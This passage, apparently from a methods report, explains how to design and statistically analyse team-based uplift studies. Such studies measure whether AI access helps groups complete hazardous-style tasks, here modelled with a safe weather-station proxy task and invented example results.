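Paskov and colleagues list several remedies. Researchers can lend participants restricted laptops, block websites, monitor use and separate the study arms. They can also offer an amnesty at the end, so that participants can admit to breaking the rules without losing their pay. The amnesty seems especially useful for teams, since participants may hesitate to report a friend if the whole team would lose its bonus. The evaluator should decide beforehand how to treat results from a team that cheated, because excluding them means discarding the work of three teammates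 who may have followed the rules.

Participants will know whether they have AI, which may affect how hard they try. Paskov and colleagues note that researchers can't fully remove such *expectancy effects*. They can ask participants at the start and again later how much they expect AI to help. In a team, one confident member may persuade the others to trust the model, so each member should answer privately.

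### Choosing a task and scoring it

The Los Alamos researchers want a task to be safe, resolving, representative, segmented and objective, in that order of importance. A task is safe if no likely mistake creates a hazard, even when people combine harmless materials in the wrong way. A battery-powered weather station would qualify, but one connected to the mains would not.

A *resolving* task is one that few or no people in the control arm can complete, which leaves room for AI to help. A team is more likely than an individual to include someone who can complete the task. If 30% of individuals can finish it alone, a random team of four has a 76% chance of including at least one of them. A task that looks hard enough in a pilot with individuals may therefore be too easy for teams, so the pilot needs some teams without AI.

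The Los Alamos task was too easy. Three of the five people without AI got through all three days, although experts had helped those who got stuck. The researchers suggest making a realistic task harder by limiting time or supplying incomplete materials. In the weather-station test, the catalogue could omit one obvious part so that people have to find a substitute. The profile should justify any obstacle like this, since an attacker with plenty of money wouldn't face many shortages.

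An interviewee in Paskov and colleagues' study suggested asking domain experts and decision-makers, before the trial starts, whether the task is *representative*. They could also record in advance what each possible result would imply about the real threat. Even a representative task follows only one route to the harm, so a null result doesn't rule out uplift on other routes.

*Segmented* tasks let people attempt a later stage after failing an earlier one. This gives the evaluator far more information than one pass-or-fail result, but it can also remove the hardest part of teamwork, which is making one person's output work as the next person's input. In the weather-station test, teams and individuals use their own work unless they miss a deadline, in which case they receive a standard replacement and continue. The test therefore has two scores, and the main one counts only stations finished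 without replacements.

| Milestone | Deadline | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Parts ordered | Session 5 | The order contains everything a working design needs, within budget |
| Circuit built | Session 8 | The sensors give readings |
| Software running | Session 10 | The station records for 24 hours without a gap |
| Readings corrected | Session 12 | Temperature is within 0.5°C of the reference instrument |
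| Outdoor run | Session 16 | Seven days of readings, at least 95% of them within the limit |

These checks are *objective* because an instrument or a written rule decides most of them. It is worth checking the final product too, because seven of the ten participants at Los Alamos passed every daily check, but laboratory analysis did not find the intended product in samples from two of them, one in each arm. Similarly, a station that records all week may have recorded the heat of its own circuit board.

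Anyone who judges part of the work, such as the quality of a design, shouldn't know which arm it came from. Long chatbot passages are easy to recognise even with names removed, so participants could fill in a short form with fixed headings. The standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues also covers how developers selected the graders and how far the graders agreed.

Before recruiting anyone, the evaluator should have a competent person complete the whole task with the supplied materials, as a technician did at Los Alamos. This can reveal problems such as a faulty sensor before 40 teams spend eight weeks on the task.

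### Recording who did what

The final score can't show why a team failed. If a station reads two degrees too high, perhaps nobody realised that the circuit was heating the sensor. Or perhaps the electronics person knew but didn't mention it, or gave a warning that the others ignored. The first is a lack of knowledge, and the other two are process loss. A better model might fix the first but not the others.

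The evaluator needs timestamped records of each person's chatbot questions, file changes, purchases and messages, as well as observers for physical work and conversation. The Los Alamos researchers recommend several observers who take notes independently and record what people do rather than guess what they are thinking. In an early version of their setup, observers noticed that the model repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

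Observers also need rules on when to help. At Los Alamos, experts gave brief guidance when someone was stuck, which produced more data on later steps but made it hard to tell what the control arm could have done unaided. In a team test, help given to one person reaches all four members, so observers should log who received it and what happened next.

Being watched may make people more diligent or more polite than usual. This will not bias the measured uplift much if observers behave the same way in every arm. It is a bigger problem for measuring absolute capability, particularly if the test is meant to represent a group whose members hide bad news from each other.

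### Ethics review and sensitive results

The Los Alamos researchers obtained approval from their laboratory's human-subjects board, and participants gave written consent. The researchers recommend formal review even when the law doesn't require it.

A team test raises extra questions for the board. Participants must be free to leave, but they may feel pressure to stay because quitting could let down three teammates and cost them a bonus. The evaluator can reduce this pressure by paying the remaining members as if the team were complete. Participants should also know that the evaluator will record their conversations and may change the team's membership, even if the exact timing of any change stays secret.

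Proxy tasks keep most dangerous information out of the test, but people using a model without content filters may still come across some. The evaluator needs a rule for stopping conversations when this happens and secure storage for the logs. Someone should also review each team's work as a whole, because four people's notes may be more sensitive together than separately.

Secrecy can hide a study's ordinary weaknesses as well as hazards. Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees will probably never be published, for security or commercial reasons. Even published summaries can omit basic details, and one interviewee complained that developers' reports often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week.

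McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers can leave sensitive details out of the public report if they give those details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that party. Most details of a team test, such as the number of people on each team, aren't sensitive, because knowing them wouldn't make anyone more dangerous.

McCaslin and colleagues developed a reporting checklist with 23 experts. It covers why the test is relevant to the threat, how it was constructed and scored, how the evaluator elicited the model's abilities, how the model performed, what it was compared with and how the developer interpreted the results. It includes the exact model version, the safeguards in use and any notable disagreements about what the results mean. They wrote it for *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions or tasks for a model, and included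 only preliminary guidance on uplift studies. For a team test, the report should also state team size, roles, rules on communication, hours per person and the number of teams. The checklist covers only the quality of the reporting, so a complete report may still describe a poor test.

### Banks already face long team tests

European banks have longer experience with this kind of exercise. In 2018 the European Central Bank published TIBER-EU, a framework for *threat-led penetration testing*, in which security specialists imitate the groups most likely to attack a particular institution. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires selected financial firms to undergo these tests, usually every three years.

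The active attack on the bank must last at least 12 weeks. An external red team must have a manager with at least five years of relevant experience and at least two other testers with at least two years each. Separate specialists first research who might attack the bank and how, work much like writing a threat actor profile. A small control team inside the bank manages the exercise without telling the ordinary defenders, and test managers from a public authority oversee it.

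In European finance, the legal minimum is three testers working for 12 weeks, which makes RAND's three-person cells look less excessive. The bank tests aren't a reason to copy the 12 weeks, because their attackers have to move slowly to avoid detection, and nobody is trying to detect a weather-station team. They are also red-team exercises without a control arm, so they can't show how much any one tool helped the attackers.

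AI developers could more usefully copy how bank tests separate jobs. One group describes the attacker, another carries out the attack, and someone outside the company watches both. A developer that writes its own profile, recruits its own participants and interprets its own results could make the test too easy at any of those steps. If bank testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access they failed to obtain themselves, so that the exercise still covers later stages. The replacement parts in the weather-station test serve the same purpose.

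### What it costs, and cheaper options

Participants' time is a large part of the cost. The Active Site trial scheduled 153 people for 156 hours each, or 23,868 person-hours. A team of 12 would qualify for Zhang's Specialized tier by headcount as well as structure, but 20 such teams in each of two arms would need more than three times as many person-hours if each person were scheduled for the same time.

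| Design | People | Hours each | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site, as scheduled | 153 | 156 | 23,868 |
| Teams of 12, 20 in each of two arms | 480 | 156 | 74,880 |
| Teams of four, 20 in each of two arms | 160 | 156 | 24,960 |
| The same, plus 80 lone people in each of two arms | 320 | 156 | 49,920 |
| Weather-station test, without the replacement exercise | 320 | 64 | 20,480 |
| Two teams of 12 as case studies | 24 | 156 | 3,744 |

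Assuming participants are paid $30 an hour, pay alone would cost about $2.2 million for the large teams and about $750,000 for the two arms of four-person teams. Specialists, observers and laboratory space would add to both totals. Recruitment could also be difficult, since the median study discussed in Paskov and colleagues' interviews had only 110 participants.

A few million dollars is not much for a large developer. Zhang asks whether misuse tests deserve budgets closer to those for corporate security, and notes that Microsoft announced a $20 billion, five-year commitment to cybersecurity in 2021. Time is a bigger constraint than money. The Los Alamos researchers doubt that anyone could run a laboratory study for every new model. They would prefer occasional large studies that show where AI helps, followed by quick tests of later models on those points.

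A cheaper option is to run two teams of 12 as case studies, both with AI. If either completes the task, the developer knows that such a group can do it. The teams would also reveal problems that teams of four rarely have, such as subgroups duplicating each other's work. But if both fail, the developer has the same problem as with the Nth Country Experiment, because two teams reveal little about how often others would succeed and nothing reliable about uplift.

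Small teams in a proper trial are better value. A trial with two arms of four-person teams takes only about 5% more person-hours than Active Site did. It can show how well teams perform and how much AI helps them, but not how an organisation with departments and several layers of management would perform. Teams of AI agents would cost even less for computer work, but they can't replace human teams in an uplift study.

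The cheapest option is to test individuals and add a stated safety margin, for example by assuming that a group performs as well as a nominal team. In the Active Site trial, 5% of people with AI completed all three core tasks, so a random group of five would have a 23% chance of including such a person. But a nominal team also succeeds if different members complete different tasks, which raises the calculated chance to 39%. The assumption is easy to state and criticise, but nobody has checked it against real teams on such tasks. The resulting estimate could be too high because of process loss, or too low because it ignores specialisation.

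A margin like this works only for absolute capability. For uplift, nobody knows whether to adjust the lone person's result up or down, so a developer whose threshold depends on uplift has no good substitute for testing teams. A developer without time to test teams before a release could restrict access based on the margin, run the small-team trial afterwards and then revise the restrictions. This won't work for a developer that publishes its model's weights, because it can't take them back.

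## How are the results of such a test analysed?

Suppose the weather-station test has ended and the evaluator has counted the stations that passed every check. These results are invented.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 16 of 80 (20%) | 28 of 80 (35%) |
| Teams of four | 8 of 20 (40%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |

The evaluator can calculate four useful differences from this table, here in percentage points.

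| Quantity | Calculation | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on individuals | 35 − 20 | 15 | 1 to 29 | Does the model help a lone attacker? |
| AI's effect on teams | 65 − 40 | 25 | −5 to 55 | Does the model help a group? |
| Team's advantage with AI | 65 − 35 | 30 | 7 to 53 | How far does a test of individuals understate what a group with the model can do? |
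| Interaction | 25 − 15 | 10 | −23 to 43 | Can uplift measured on individuals stand in for a group's uplift? |

A developer whose threshold concerns novices, like OpenAI's, mainly needs to know AI's effect on individuals. If the threshold concerns uplift to small cells, like Meta's, the developer needs to know AI's effect on teams. A developer that only has time to test individuals could add a margin to their results, based on how much better teams with AI do than individuals with AI. The interaction, which is the difference between AI's effect on teams and its effect on individuals, shows whether developers can keep measuring uplift with lone participants.

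Anthropic's threshold on novel weapons depends mostly on what a team can accomplish with the model, so the most relevant result is that 65% of teams with AI finished. The 95% confidence interval for that figure is about 43% to 82%, so even the low end is well above the 25% that the evaluator chose beforehand as the sign of a dangerous capability. However, the results don't settle whether AI gave teams any uplift, because the interval for its effect ranges from slightly worse performance to an enormous improvement.

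AI's estimated effect is larger for teams than for individuals, but it is statistically significant only for individuals, because there are 80 individuals per arm and just 20 teams. The results therefore don't show that AI helps individuals but not groups. To find out whether the two effects differ, the evaluator has to estimate the interaction between AI access and working in a team, and here its confidence interval is too wide to tell.

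Whether teams or individuals gain more from AI also depends on the scale. AI adds more percentage points to the success rate for teams, but it multiplies the rate by 1.75 for individuals and by only 1.6 for teams. Logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no outcomes, compares odds, and on that scale teams gain more. The evaluator should therefore choose the scale and one main quantity before seeing the data, to avoid the temptation to report whichever combination looks best.

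### Why a team counts as one observation

A team that builds one station counts as one result. If the evaluator counted every member of a successful team as a success, the 20 teams with AI would look like 80 people with 52 successes. The calculated margin of error would halve, even though no more stations had been built. If AI had no effect, the chance of a false alarm would then be about 33% instead of the intended 5%.

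Some outcomes are measured for each person, such as a score on an electronics exam at the end of the project, but teammates' scores still aren't independent. *Design and analysis of trials with a partially nested design* discusses the same problem in medicine, where patients in a therapy group affect each other and so tend to have similar outcomes. Treating these outcomes as independent makes a trial look more precise than it is.

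Statisticians measure this similarity with the *intraclass correlation*, written ρ (rho), which is the share of the total variation in scores that lies between teams rather than within them. For teams of *m* people, the number of participants needed rises by a factor called the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

With four people per team and an intraclass correlation (ρ) of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, so 80 people in teams provide about as much information as 42 people working separately. The 80 people would count in full if teammates were no more alike than strangers (ρ = 0), but as only 20 observations if teammates always got the same score (ρ = 1). Nobody knows ρ in advance for work like this, so the evaluator has to estimate it from a pilot, and should publish the value found in the main test to help others plan theirs.

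Comparing teams with people working alone complicates the analysis, because only one arm is grouped. Medical researchers call such a trial *partially clustered* or *partially nested*. Lange, Kasza and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Size Calculations for Partially Clustered Trials*, give the example of a trial with newborn babies, some of them twins or triplets. They warn that a trial can be too small or needlessly large if its planners ignore this structure. In the weather-station test, exam scores have a design effect of 1 for people working alone and 1.9 for team members. The average design effect for the comparison is therefore about 1.45, assuming that the scores vary equally in both arms.

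That assumption may be wrong, since working in a team could make people's scores more alike or spread them out. *Appropriate statistical methods for analysing partially nested randomised controlled trials* (Candlish, Teare and colleagues, 2018) tests how methods of analysis perform under several conditions, including different amounts of variation between arms. *Recommendations for the analysis of individually randomised controlled trials with clustering* (Flight, Allison and colleagues, 2016) compares five approaches using four real trials. Both papers deal with continuous outcomes such as exam scores, so an evaluator can use them to analyse members' scores but not whether a station worked.

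### How many teams are enough?

A test's *power* is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Evaluators often aim for 80% power with a two-sided 5% significance threshold. For success rates of *p*₁ without AI and *p*₂ with it, a standard approximation for the number of observations per arm is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the power. The table uses 76 people per arm, about the size of the Active Site trial, and assumes a 20% success rate without AI.

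| Each arm contains | Smallest rise from 20% that the test would reliably detect |
|---|---|
| 76 people working alone | To about 40% |
| The same 76 people in 19 teams of four | To about 61% |
| 316 people in 79 teams of four | To about 40% |

Putting people into teams therefore roughly doubles the smallest detectable effect. The approximation also somewhat understates this minimum for 19 teams, because the exact tests that suit small numbers have less power.

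Even without AI, teams will probably also succeed more often than individuals, which leaves less room for improvement. If 20% of individuals succeed, a random group of four has a 59% chance of including at least one person who would succeed alone. If real teams succeeded at that rate without AI, their success rate with AI would have to reach about 94% for a test with 19 teams per arm to detect the difference reliably.

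In the weather-station test, the evaluator had decided that an uplift of 15 percentage points would be material. If teams succeed 40% of the time without AI, a test with 20 teams per arm has only about a 16% chance of detecting a rise to 55%. Reaching 80% power would take 171 teams, or 684 people, in each arm. This design can show what teams can do with AI, but it can reliably detect only a very large uplift.

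Estimating an interaction takes even more data. AI's effect on individuals is the difference between two arms, whereas the interaction is the difference between two such differences, so it contains the random error of all four arms. With equal arms, its variance (the square of its standard error) is twice as large. Compensating for this takes twice as many observations per arm, and there are four arms instead of two, so an interaction as large as the main effect requires four times as many observations in total. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the same multiple. An interaction half as large would require sixteen times as many.

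With the invented results, the weather-station test could reliably detect an interaction only if it were about 47 points or larger. More than four fifths of the uncertainty comes from the team arms, so adding lone participants would help little. Moving people from the lone arms into teams would reduce the variance by only about 10%, if each pair of arms with the same access to AI kept its 160 people but had 27 teams and 52 lone participants instead of 20 teams and 80 lone participants.

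Power calculations are only as reliable as the success rate they assume for participants without AI. Hong and colleagues expected 58.5% of the internet arm in the Active Site trial to complete molecular cloning, but 18% did. Using the observed success rates, they calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing all three core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

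*Principles and Guidelines* recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for novel claims about AI's effects, because false positives could mislead a young field. That is sensible for academic claims, but with 19 teams per arm, the success rate would then have to rise from 20% to about 71%. For a developer deciding on a release, missing a real danger may be worse than a false alarm, so the developer shouldn't treat every p-value above 0.005 as reassuring.

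Hong and colleagues instead used a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit from AI and has more power to find one, but can't show that AI made people do worse. With 19 teams, the added power would also be small, since the success rate would still have to rise from 20% to about 56% for the test to detect a benefit.

### Should anyone test for significance at all?

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which reports a ten-person pilot by Los Alamos researchers, argues that formal hypothesis testing doesn't make sense for uplift studies. It favours measuring success at many points in the task and documenting how people use the AI.

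A single yes-or-no answer wastes most of what a long test can reveal, especially when there are few teams. But detailed observation can't replace comparing teams that have the model with teams that don't. Observers may see a team solve its hardest problem with the model's advice and still not know whether the team would have solved it anyway. Instead of a yes-or-no answer, evaluators can report an estimate of the difference between the two groups, with its confidence interval, alongside the observations.

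The Active Site trial is a good model because its analysts combined a simple main result with several methods that use more of the data. They registered one primary outcome in advance, and wrote the analysis plan and code before they learned who had been in which arm. They made several changes before that point. For example, they replaced the original test with an exact one because so few people had succeeded, and they lowered the amount of virus that counted as success because participants had received only small volumes of the DNA they needed.

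### Using time and partial progress

In a success rate, a team that finishes in the tenth session counts the same as one that finishes in the sixteenth. A *time-to-success curve* captures the difference by showing the estimated share of teams that have finished by each point in the test. The evaluator can summarise each curve by the average time to success up to a fixed cut-off, counting the full period for teams that have not finished by then.

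In Active Site's cell culture task, this average was 33.3 days with AI and 39.3 days without, over a period of about 53 days. That difference was significant (p = 0.02), but the difference in final success rates was just short of significance. The method also works when fewer than half of the participants succeed. Hong and colleagues couldn't calculate a median time for cloning or virus production because most people never finished, but they could still compare the averages.

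Measuring time doesn't help when there are too few successes, though. For the full sequence of three core tasks, the averages were 52.0 days with AI and 51.9 without, because nearly everyone in both arms had failed by the end. The evaluator then learns more from partial progress.

The weather station has five milestones, so each team can be scored from 0 to 5 according to the last one it reached without replacement parts. *Ordinal regression* estimates how much AI changes the odds of getting further. It uses the order of the scores without assuming that every step is equally hard. Hong and colleagues used a version that assumes AI changes the odds by the same factor at every step.

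That assumption can hide differences between steps. In Active Site's cloning task, 29% of people with AI and 24% of people without it reached an intermediate milestone, but only 16% and 18% completed the final step. The odds ratio was about 1.3 at the milestone and 0.8 at the end. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but if AI does help people start and doesn't help them finish, a single odds ratio will describe neither effect well. The evaluator should always report the results for each step as well.

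Evaluators can also reduce noise by giving everyone a short practical test before the project begins and adjusting each team's result for its starting ability. For a graded outcome, a starting score that correlates at 0.5 with the result removes a quarter of the variance, so 20 teams give about as much precision as 27 would without the adjustment. In Active Site, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a reasoning test had nearly twice the odds of succeeding at cell culture, but they took that test at the end of the trial. An evaluator who wants to adjust for such scores should collect them before assigning people to arms, so that access to AI can't affect the scores.

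### Following teams from session to session

The evaluator can also score each project after every session, for example by the share of requirements it meets so far. A *repeated-measures model* uses all these scores together:

*y*ⱼₜ = β₀ + β₁*A*ⱼ + β₂*T*ⱼ + β₃*A*ⱼ*T*ⱼ + β₄*t* + β₅*A*ⱼ*t* + *u*ⱼ + *e*ⱼₜ

Here *y*ⱼₜ is the score of project *j* in session *t*. *A* is 1 if the project has AI and 0 if it doesn't, and *T* is 1 for a team and 0 for a lone participant. β₃ is the interaction, β₄ is the improvement per session without AI, and β₅ is the extra improvement per session with AI. The term *u*ⱼ accounts for some teams and people being better than others throughout, and *e*ⱼₜ is the remaining noise. If the evaluator numbers the sessions so that the last one is zero, β₁ is AI's effect on individuals at the end of the test.

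Without *u*ⱼ, the model would treat 20 teams scored in 14 sessions as 280 unrelated observations and overstate how much information the scores provide. If scores from the same team have a correlation of 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 13 × 0.6 = 8.8, so the 280 scores provide about as much information on a team's average level as 32 independent ones. Adding sessions could raise that figure only to about 33, so raising it much further would require more teams.

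Repeated scores are most useful for studying change. A positive β₅ would suggest that AI's advantage grows over time, so that a one-session test would understate uplift. Because teams improve at different speeds, the model should let the trend vary by team. Otherwise, the estimated trend will look too certain. Testing whether AI's advantage grows faster for teams than for individuals requires another term, which the evaluator is unlikely to estimate well with 20 teams.

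A trend can also appear because the model changed during the test. Active Site's participants got access to GPT-5 when OpenAI released it on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. If people with AI had improved sharply after that, it would have been unclear whether they had learned to use AI better or had a better model. The weather-station test didn't have this problem because its model was fixed.

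### Borrowing information between tasks and arms

*Bayesian pooling* combines several noisy results on the assumption that they are related. Hong and colleagues' model treated AI's effects on the five laboratory tasks as similar but not identical, so each task's estimate moved towards the average of all five. The model also gave each participant an overall skill level. Models that included skill levels predicted the data better than models that didn't, which is further evidence that results from the same person (or, in a team test, the same team) should be analysed together.

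The raw results for the core sequence suggested that AI reduced the success rate, multiplying it by 0.79. Pooling raised the estimate to 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Few people completed the whole sequence, but the pooled estimate also drew on the individual tasks, and the AI arm had done better on most of them. Whether 1.32 is the better estimate depends on whether AI's effects on those tasks are similar, and the poor advice on cloning gives some reason to doubt that they are.

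In a team test, the evaluator could pool lone participants and teams in the same way. This would make the estimate for teams more precise, but only by assuming that AI affects both similarly, and the test was meant to find out whether it does. The table shows how this assumption affects the invented weather-station results.

| Assumption about the interaction | AI's effect on teams, in percentage points | 95% interval |
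|---|---|---|
| None, using only the teams' data | 25 | −5 to 55 |
| Probably within 60 points of zero | 23 | −4 to 50 |
| Probably within 20 points of zero | 19 | 0 to 38 |

The strongest assumption narrows the interval by almost 40% with the same number of teams. An evaluator who pools the arms should publish a table like this, so that readers can see how much of the precision comes from the assumption.

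### When people leave

In the Active Site study, 84% of participants attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. If each participant in a team test has an 84% chance of staying to the end, and participants leave independently, a team of four has about a 50% chance of keeping all its members, and a team of 12 has about a 12% chance. Teams in long tests will therefore often lose members, so the evaluator needs a rule for handling this before the test begins.

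| Rule | Whom the result describes | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse every team as assigned | Groups that may lose members | May understate a group that keeps everyone |
| Analyse only complete teams | Groups that keep everyone | Teams may lose people because they are doing badly |
| Replace people who leave | Groups that can recruit | Newcomers bring fresh ideas, and lone participants have no equivalent |

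The first rule, which medical researchers call *intention to treat*, is the best choice for the main analysis, and *Principles and Guidelines* recommends it. Active Site's main analysis kept all 153 people in their assigned arms, and a second analysis covered only the regular attenders. Thirteen people with AI and 12 without it fell short of the attendance requirement, so AI doesn't seem to have affected who stayed.

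Leaving out teams that lost members can be very misleading. Suppose 10 of 20 teams keep all their members, and seven of these and three of the other 10 finish. The success rate is 50% for all teams but 70% for complete ones. If the other teams lost people because their projects were already failing, the 70% overstates how often an average team would succeed if it kept everyone.

Dropout also ends a lone participant's project, whereas a team that loses one of its four members may still finish. Part of the team's advantage therefore comes from resilience, which belongs in the result because real groups have it too. The evaluator should still report how many lone participants dropped out, since readers may otherwise attribute the whole advantage to better technical work.

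People in the control arm who use AI against the rules should stay in the main analysis too. Analysts can then repeat the analysis without them and their teams to see whether the result changes. Four of the 76 people in Active Site's internet arm admitted to occasionally using AI, and excluding them didn't change any conclusions.

### Did dividing the work cause the result?

If teams beat individuals, it may be because they divided the work or because each successful team had one very able member. Comparing real teams with nominal ones (the same number of people working separately) shows how much better the real teams did, but the evaluator needs the logs to find out how they did it.

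The simplest check is to record who completed each milestone. If one person did nearly everything in most of the successful teams, division of labour can't explain much of their success. The evaluator can summarise this with an *effective number of contributors*, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each member's share of the work. For a team of four, it is 4 if each member does a quarter of the work, and 1.9 if one does 70% and the others do 10% each. Shares measured by time or file changes can mislead, though, because one short warning may save the project.

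Failed handovers show where teamwork broke down. To find them, two people who don't know which teams had AI can read the logs separately and mark each point where one member needed something from another. They then record whether it arrived and whether the recipient could use it. Suppose that seven of the 20 teams with AI failed, and in four of them a member's notes contained the fact that would have fixed the station. Those four failed because of poor communication rather than missing knowledge. If better communication would have let all four succeed, the success rate would have been 85% instead of 65%. The 85% is a rough upper estimate for a group whose members already work well together.

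Even good logs show only what happened within each team. If teams that divided their work evenly succeeded more often, the division may have helped, or abler teams may have been better at both organising and building. The logs cannot show which explanation is right, because the division of work was not randomly assigned.

To test the cause directly, the evaluator can remove a role from randomly chosen teams. Those teams would have a second electronics person instead of a programmer, so every team would still have four members. These invented success rates show what the evaluator would look for.

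| | With a programmer | Without a programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Team without AI | 40% | 15% |
| Team with AI | 65% | 60% |

Losing the programmer lowers scores by 25 points for teams without AI but by only 5 for teams with AI, which would suggest that the model can do most of the programmer's job. But this is another interaction, so a full trial would need a great many teams.

The evaluator can get some of this information with little extra effort from the weather-station test's replacement exercise, in which each team loses a member after the main scores are final. If the evaluator randomly chooses which role to remove, five of the 20 teams in each arm will lose their programmer, five their electronics person, and so on. The evaluator can compare each team's speed and mistakes with its own earlier record, which removes some of the noise from differences between teams. With five teams per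 role, the evaluator could detect only a very large effect, such as every team that loses its programmer making no further progress.

### When a test finds no effect

Suppose 8 of the 20 teams in each arm had finished. The estimated uplift would be zero, but the 95% confidence interval would run from −30 to +30 percentage points. The data would be compatible with an uplift twice as large as the one the evaluator considered material, so they would not support a press release saying that the model gives groups no meaningful help.

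To support a claim of safety, the evaluator has to show that any uplift is smaller than the level that matters. This is called *equivalence testing*, and *Principles and Guidelines* suggests it for effects that researchers expect to be small or absent. In this example, the top of the confidence interval would have to be below 15 points. If AI had no effect, the test would need about 168 teams per arm to have an 80% chance of meeting that condition. Few developers will run a test that big before a release, so most team tests will probably be inconclusive.

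A small test with no successes is also only weak evidence that the true success rate is low. If none of the 20 teams with AI finishes, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 5% would take 59 teams, all failing. If only two large teams are run as case studies and both fail, the upper limit is 78%.

The evaluator can prevent some of this confusion by writing down at least three possible conclusions before the test: the uplift is material, the uplift is too small to matter, or the test is inconclusive. In their reporting checklist, McCaslin and colleagues similarly ask developers to state what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong, and whether they wrote this down in advance. A developer should also decide beforehand what it will do if the test is inconclusive, because with 20 teams that is the most likely outcome. For example,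 it could keep its restrictions in place until it has better evidence.

The wording of the published result also matters. For the invented results at the start, an accurate summary would be: "Among newly formed teams of four with mixed technical backgrounds, access to this model raised completion of an eight-week project by an estimated 25 percentage points (95% confidence interval −5 to 55), compared with internet search alone." This shows that the effect may be large but that the test was too small to be sure.
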